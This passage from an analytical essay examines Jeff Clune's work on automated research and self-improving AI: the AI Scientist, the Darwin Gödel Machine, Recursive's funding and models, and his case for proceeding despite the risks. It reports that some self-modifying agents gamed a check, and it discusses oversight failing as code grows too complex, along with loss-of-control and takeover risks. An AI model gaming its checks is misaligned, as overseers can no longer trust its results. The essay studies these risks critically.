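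Critics also doubt that a good final paper is enough to show that an AI agent can do research. *AI scientists produce results* (2026) concludes that current agents carry out the steps of research without reasoning scientifically, and that judging them by results can't detect this. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* criticises blind peer review as a test because reviewers are overstretched and their decisions depend partly on chance. In that study, agents instead tackled the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the work. The researchers used their conclusion as the title of an article about the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, though they tested only two cases.

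These problems will matter more if Clune achieves what he wants next. In UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), he imagines communities of AI agents in which each discovery builds on earlier ones. A misleading result in an early paper could then spread through the work that builds on it.

The team withdrew its papers to avoid setting a precedent, but it released the code under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. Someone with fewer scruples could generate papers and submit them without disclosing how they were made. On the strict reading of Clune's oath, this is a good argument for holding the code back until journals and conferences had rules in place. The benefit of release is that outsiders can find faults the builders missed, and Kasirzadeh was able to test the system because it was open. But openness doesn't stop misuse,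 and the burden falls mainly on reviewers who had no say in the decision.

### What a university post makes possible

Clune's university post gives him access to public and charitable money. The main grants on his CV since he joined UBC are below.

| Funder | Year | Canadian dollars |
|---|---|---|
| NSERC, Canada's science and engineering research council | 2022 | 205,000 |
| Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organisation | 2023 | 672,000 |
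| Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker | 2023 | 134,000 |
| Center for AI Safety, a non-profit | 2024 | 423,101 in computing for safety research |
| Killam research fellowship | 2024 | 110,000, including a year without teaching |
| Apple | 2025 | 55,000 |

With two small private gifts, these come to about 1.63 million dollars. The amount for his Canada CIFAR AI Chair is confidential. The computing from the Center for AI Safety makes up about a quarter of the disclosed total and is the only item labelled as safety research, though other grants may also have paid for safety work. His Vector Institute profile lists "AI Safety & Existential Risk" among his interests.

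This is enough to pay for students and experiments but far too little to train a leading model, which Bengio and colleagues associate with billion-dollar supercomputers. The AI Scientist depends on companies instead. The later version uses OpenAI's models to generate ideas and review papers, and Anthropic's Claude to write code. Six of the Nature paper's eight authors worked for Sakana AI as employees or consultants. Clune received no money from Sakana AI, and the project had no connection with DeepMind.

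The university's clearest contribution was its ethics review. The ethics board treated the workshop's reviewers as participants in an experiment, with a right to know about it and to opt out. Clune oversaw the application to the board. UBC already had this process, though a company could set up a similar one.

A university also makes it easier to talk about unfinished work. When Heaven spoke to him a few weeks after his move to OpenAI, Clune was happy to discuss past research but would not say what his new team was doing. But OpenAI and DeepMind published much of the work he later did there, and Sakana AI released The AI Scientist's code.

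University research isn't necessarily low-risk either. Bengio and colleagues want regulators to spare academic work on "small, predictable AI models" from needless bureaucracy. The AI Scientist is partly an academic project and cheap to run, but the models it uses are neither small nor predictable. A rule based on who does the research, or on how much computing they buy, could easily fail to cover systems like it.

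Clune has said little publicly directly comparing universities with companies. He told Heaven that he and OpenAI were "a marriage made in heaven". In the March 2023 interview, he said he likes very ambitious ideas and uses as much computing power as he can get. Companies have far more of it than universities, but he didn't give that as a reason for any of his moves. He has not publicly explained why he left OpenAI or why his role at DeepMind ended.

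## His argument for building self-improving AI despite the risks

Clune explained his latest move much more fully in a 2026 essay on why he works on self-improving AI, a question he considers especially relevant now that he has co-founded Recursive. The company's full name is Recursive Superintelligence, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than people.

Recursive has eight founders, according to The Star's *Notable researchers join US$4bil effort to build self-improving AI* (2026). Richard Socher, formerly of Salesforce, is chief executive. The others include Tim Rocktäschel, one of the three people behind the concept of Genie, as well as Yuandong Tian, Josh Tobin, Tim Shi and Caiming Xiong. In May 2026 the company announced that it had raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. GV (Google Ventures) and Greycroft led the round, and Nvidia and AMD Ventures took part,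 according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. Recursive calls self-improvement the "fastest path to superintelligence" and plans to automate AI research first, then other sciences.

In June, Recursive published its first results in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), which describes a system that takes a target, proposes an idea, writes the code, runs an experiment and uses the result to choose the next one. The system set records on three benchmarks: training a language model on a fixed budget, training a small model quickly, and speeding up the low-level programs that run on AI chips. In July, Amazon (2026) announced that Recursive would spend $410 million on Amazon's cloud services over several years. In *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal*, Dina (2026) reports that this is about two-thirds of the money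 Recursive raised, and that Recursive calls it the smallest such deal it will sign.

Recursive's first model, Flint, followed on 21 October. *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a free coding model with 40 billion parameters, of which only 2.5 billion are used for any one word or fragment of code. Recursive says its research system helped build nearly every part of Flint, alongside a small team of people, in under four months. The system was helping to build a different AI, as already happens in the leading labs, rather than a new version of itself. Full self-improvement would require feeding the results back into the system that produced them.

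### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Clune's group at UBC had already built a small system that does this, described in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), with Clune as one of two senior authors. The name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change would help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead.

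The system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that gives the model tools and a way of working. The model never changes, but the agent can rewrite the program:

1. The system picks an agent from an archive, which at first holds only the original. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The agent studies the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes a new feature for itself.
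3. It adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten coding tasks, then on more if it does well. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

Rewriting an agent is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues call this a key assumption.

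They ran the loop for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench (problems in real software projects) and Polyglot (tasks in several programming languages). They also tested the best agents from each run with other language models and on the other benchmark.

| Test | Original agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
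| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The gain is real, since it carries over to other models and tasks, though only weakly from Polyglot to SWE-bench. Its exact size is less certain. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search but 30.7% on the whole benchmark, because the top score on a small sample is partly luck. The SWE-bench scores also come from a subset of tasks, so 50% may be a little high.

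Most of the improvements were ones a good engineer would make, such as editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, or trying a problem several times and having a model pick the best attempt. The archive also mattered. Two agents in the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and a version of the system that always built on its latest agent did worse. A version in which the original agent made all the changes also did worse.

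People still fixed the language model, the tests and the rules for choosing agents. Researchers have since relaxed some of these limits. *Hyperagents*, one of the successors that *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists, can also edit the procedure it uses to improve itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which takes an agent's line of descendants into account.

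For safety, Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in an isolated environment with time limits and restricted network access, let it change only its own code, and kept a full record of the changes. They found no evidence of malicious behaviour, but Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, reports that some agents gamed a check, which the researchers could see from the record. The record worked as a safeguard because people could still understand the changes. It would be a much weaker one for a system that made thousands of changes in parallel, and Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could produce code too complex for people to oversee.

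### His warnings in 2019 and 2020

In his 2019 paper on AI-generating algorithms, Clune called this research "more dangerous" than building AI piece by piece, because it tries to start a runaway process that ends in something smarter than people. He warned that someone might combine the right ingredients with enough computing power and realise only afterwards that it had worked. People would also have less control over the resulting AI's values and would probably understand it less well. He worried in particular that researchers might speed up the process by copying the competition in nature, which could favour violent or deceptive agents. He also asked whether simulated agents might suffer, as animals did during evolution, and whether society should ban algorithms that cause such suffering.

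A year later, *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) explained why open-ended systems are hard to control. The paper distinguished between the designer's goal, what the algorithm rewards and the goals of the resulting agents. In ordinary machine learning, the reward is usually a direct translation of the designer's goal, but in an open-ended system it is more like a guess about which conditions will lead to something valuable.

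Ecoffet and colleagues use evolution as their example, treating it as if its purpose were to produce beneficial intelligence. Evolution rewarded only survival and reproduction, yet it produced people who use birth control. The researchers think nearly everything of moral worth in human life comes from this break with evolution. But it is a worrying precedent for anyone trying to design safe AI, because people ended up pursuing things that evolution never rewarded.

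They did not know whether anyone could steer such a process safely. Breeders turned wolves into friendly dogs, but the cane toads people released in Australia failed to solve the problem they were brought in for and caused ecological havoc. The paper offers "few confident recommendations" and instead proposes experiments, such as splitting one run into several copies and measuring how far they drift apart. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) builds on this work and still treats control as unsolved. It warns that guidance that works early on may stop working as the system changes.

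### The argument of the 2026 essay

Clune, in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, gives three reasons for going ahead, which lead to a conclusion about what he should do:

1. Superintelligence would bring tremendous benefits, and these will probably outweigh the harm.
2. Humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI.
3. Open-ended algorithms and self-improvement can help make AI safer.
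4. Therefore he should work on it and try to make it go as well as possible.

The benefits he has in mind include cures for all diseases, an end to material scarcity, nearly free personal education and a way to meet human needs without destroying ecosystems.

The argument also depends on his claim, which he hardly defends, that a good outcome is more likely if people like him take part. He writes that the field needs "the best and brightest minds", especially people who care about safety. He respects those who refuse to do this work, but doesn't say why they are wrong.

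Clune says he has lost sleep over the risks and takes them "extremely seriously", but he describes them much less specifically than he did in 2019. He says open-ended algorithms are creative and can surprise people, and he expects "massive disruption" that will force society to rethink how it shares resources. He doesn't say how superintelligence might cause a catastrophe or how likely he thinks one is. He cites the 2019 and 2020 papers as evidence of his concern without saying whether anyone has solved the problems they describe, and he doesn't mention the suffering of simulated agents.

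His commitments for Recursive are also general. He says the company will "prioritize safety and alignment", expand that work as its AI becomes more powerful, and do its utmost to benefit humanity. He doesn't specify a safety budget, a role for outside auditors or a test result that would make the company stop, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether Recursive had kept its word. In the Science paper he co-wrote with Bengio, he asked AI companies for much more definite promises.

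His basic position has not changed since 2019. He thought then that the benefits outweighed the risks and that society would probably build this technology if it could. But he also wrote that AI "could prove an exception to the rule" that technology does more good than harm, and he wrote "if it is inevitable", whereas he now says it is inevitable. In 2019 he concluded from these beliefs that he should publish the idea and call for more research, partly so that society could prepare. He now concludes that he should build the technology at a company whose aim is superintelligence, and that conclusion needs stronger support.

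### Is self-improving AI inevitable?

In 2019 Clune said he struggled to think of a powerful technology that people had not invented soon after they became able to. Human reproductive cloning is a possible counterexample, since many countries ban it and nobody has credibly shown that a baby has been cloned. But it only shows that restraint is possible, because cloning babies offers little profit or military advantage, while self-improving AI could offer a great deal of both.

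According to Stuff, Anthropic, which is itself automating much of its research, wrote in 2026 that recursive self-improvement is "not inevitable". Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that several AI leaders joined a call in September to slow AI development. Competition among these leaders is supposed to make recursive self-improvement inevitable, so their call gives some reason to doubt that it is, although calling for a slowdown is much easier than reaching an agreement that holds.

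Schlak (2026) reports in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* that Clune gives self-improving AI about a 10% chance of arriving within two years and a 50% chance within five. If he is right, there is an even chance that the world has at least five more years to agree on rules.

His earlier forecast, from December 2022, was a 30% chance of AGI by 2030. The following March he said he might now be "a little bit more aggressive". By AGI he meant AI that could do half of the paid work of 2023, and he warned that a stricter definition would mean a later date. The two forecasts are about different events, so comparing them doesn't show whether he now expects faster progress.

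Other researchers see bigger obstacles. Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI at Stanford and was about to join OpenAI, told Schlak that people still decide which code the AI should improve and that AI can't judge its own results well enough. The first point applies to Recursive's system, which works towards a target it has been given. Clune thinks solutions to all the obstacles exist and only need refining, and he compares the field to image generation a decade ago. Yang is not sure that AI will ever improve itself without people. If it can't, fully self-improving AI is not inevitable, even if nobody tries to stop it.

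Clune is probably right that he couldn't prevent self-improving AI by staying out. But every researcher and investor in the field can say the same, and together they are the reason it will happen. If enough of them stayed out, it might not happen, or might happen much later. Clune doesn't answer this objection in the essay or discuss coordination between companies or governments.

### Do the benefits outweigh the risks?

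At the end of the essay, Clune says that the benefits "are more likely to outweigh the risks". That is not enough if the worst outcome is bad enough. Suppose that success would be worth $B$, that failure would cost $L$, and that the probability of failure is $p$. Going ahead is better on average than never building the technology only if

$$(1-p)B > pL, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{L}{B} < \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

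If $p$ were 10%, success would be nine times as likely as failure, but the gamble would still be bad if failure did more than nine times as much harm as success did good. Human extinction or a permanent loss of control could easily do that much harm, because it would also take away everything future generations might have had.

Clune accepted a similar point in 2019, when he wrote that even a 1% chance of a civilisation-ending asteroid would justify working out how to prevent it. He does say in the essay that the technology is "likely to be massively net beneficial", which could mean he has weighed the size of the outcomes as well as their probability. But he gives no estimate of $p$ or $L$, so readers can't check whether he has.

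His best reply is that waiting would also do harm. He writes about parents losing children to leukaemia and people watching their own parents decline with Alzheimer's disease, and a ten-year delay would mean many more such deaths. This is a serious argument against stopping for good. It is weaker against a limited delay that made the technology much safer, since people could still develop cures later but could not undo a permanent loss of control.

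The benefits Clune lists also don't show that AI should improve itself, because most of them would come from any sufficiently capable AI. In 2019 he thought that building AI piece by piece was likely to be safer. Self-improvement mainly adds speed, so he would need to show that the extra speed is worth the extra danger.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, thinks it clearly isn't. He told the Associated Press, in the article that Fortune carries, that fully autonomous self-improvement is "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". He was responding to Anthropic's progress, not Clune's, but the objection applies equally to Recursive. John Thickstun of Cornell University is calmer. He points out in the same article that developers have used each generation of models to help build the next for years, and that experiments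 in getting AI to improve AI had brought only minor gains.

Expert opinion is closer to Aguirre's worry than to Thickstun's calm. In a 2025 survey, 20 of 25 AI experts rated the automation of AI research a severe and urgent risk, according to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026). The sample is small, and people can consider a risk severe but still worth taking, as Clune does.

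### Does another careful developer help?

Clune's most concrete evidence that he can make the field safer is a set of methods that he and others at Recursive have worked on. Rainbow Teaming generates varied prompts designed to make a model misbehave, and Automated Capability Discovery has a model explore what models can do. Developers can then fix the weaknesses these searches find. This is a good reason to use open-ended search in safety testing, but a laboratory could do that without trying to build superintelligence. Like other tests, these methods can't rule out danger, and a system that keeps changing itself would need retesting after every change.

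Socher has a different argument. According to Thought Economics, he thinks that having several superintelligences would drive the net risk of catastrophe towards zero, which would mean that another developer makes the world safer. But more systems could also raise the risk. If ten systems each had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one doing so would be $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or almost 10%. Socher's claim therefore depends on the other systems detecting a failure and stopping it in time, which nobody has shown they could do.

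Recursive could also speed up the race. It presents itself as taking the fastest path, and its published benchmark records give competitors something to beat. However, much larger companies were already trying to automate AI research, so one startup may make little difference to their pace. A company with so little influence may also be unable to make the whole field safer. It could still have a large effect on safety if others adopted its methods, which would be easier if it published its safety work and kept its capability advances to itself. So far, its best-known releases are benchmark records and a coding model.

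Clune also has a financial interest in the answer, since as a co-founder of Recursive he presumably owns part of a company whose value depends on self-improving AI going ahead. He mentions the company at the start of the essay but doesn't discuss how it might affect his judgement. His stake doesn't make his argument wrong, and he held the main beliefs behind it years before Recursive existed, so they didn't come from the money. The stake matters more if new evidence shows that the risks are greater than he thought, because changing course would now mean disappointing investors and abandoning a plan that has already committed $410 million to computing.
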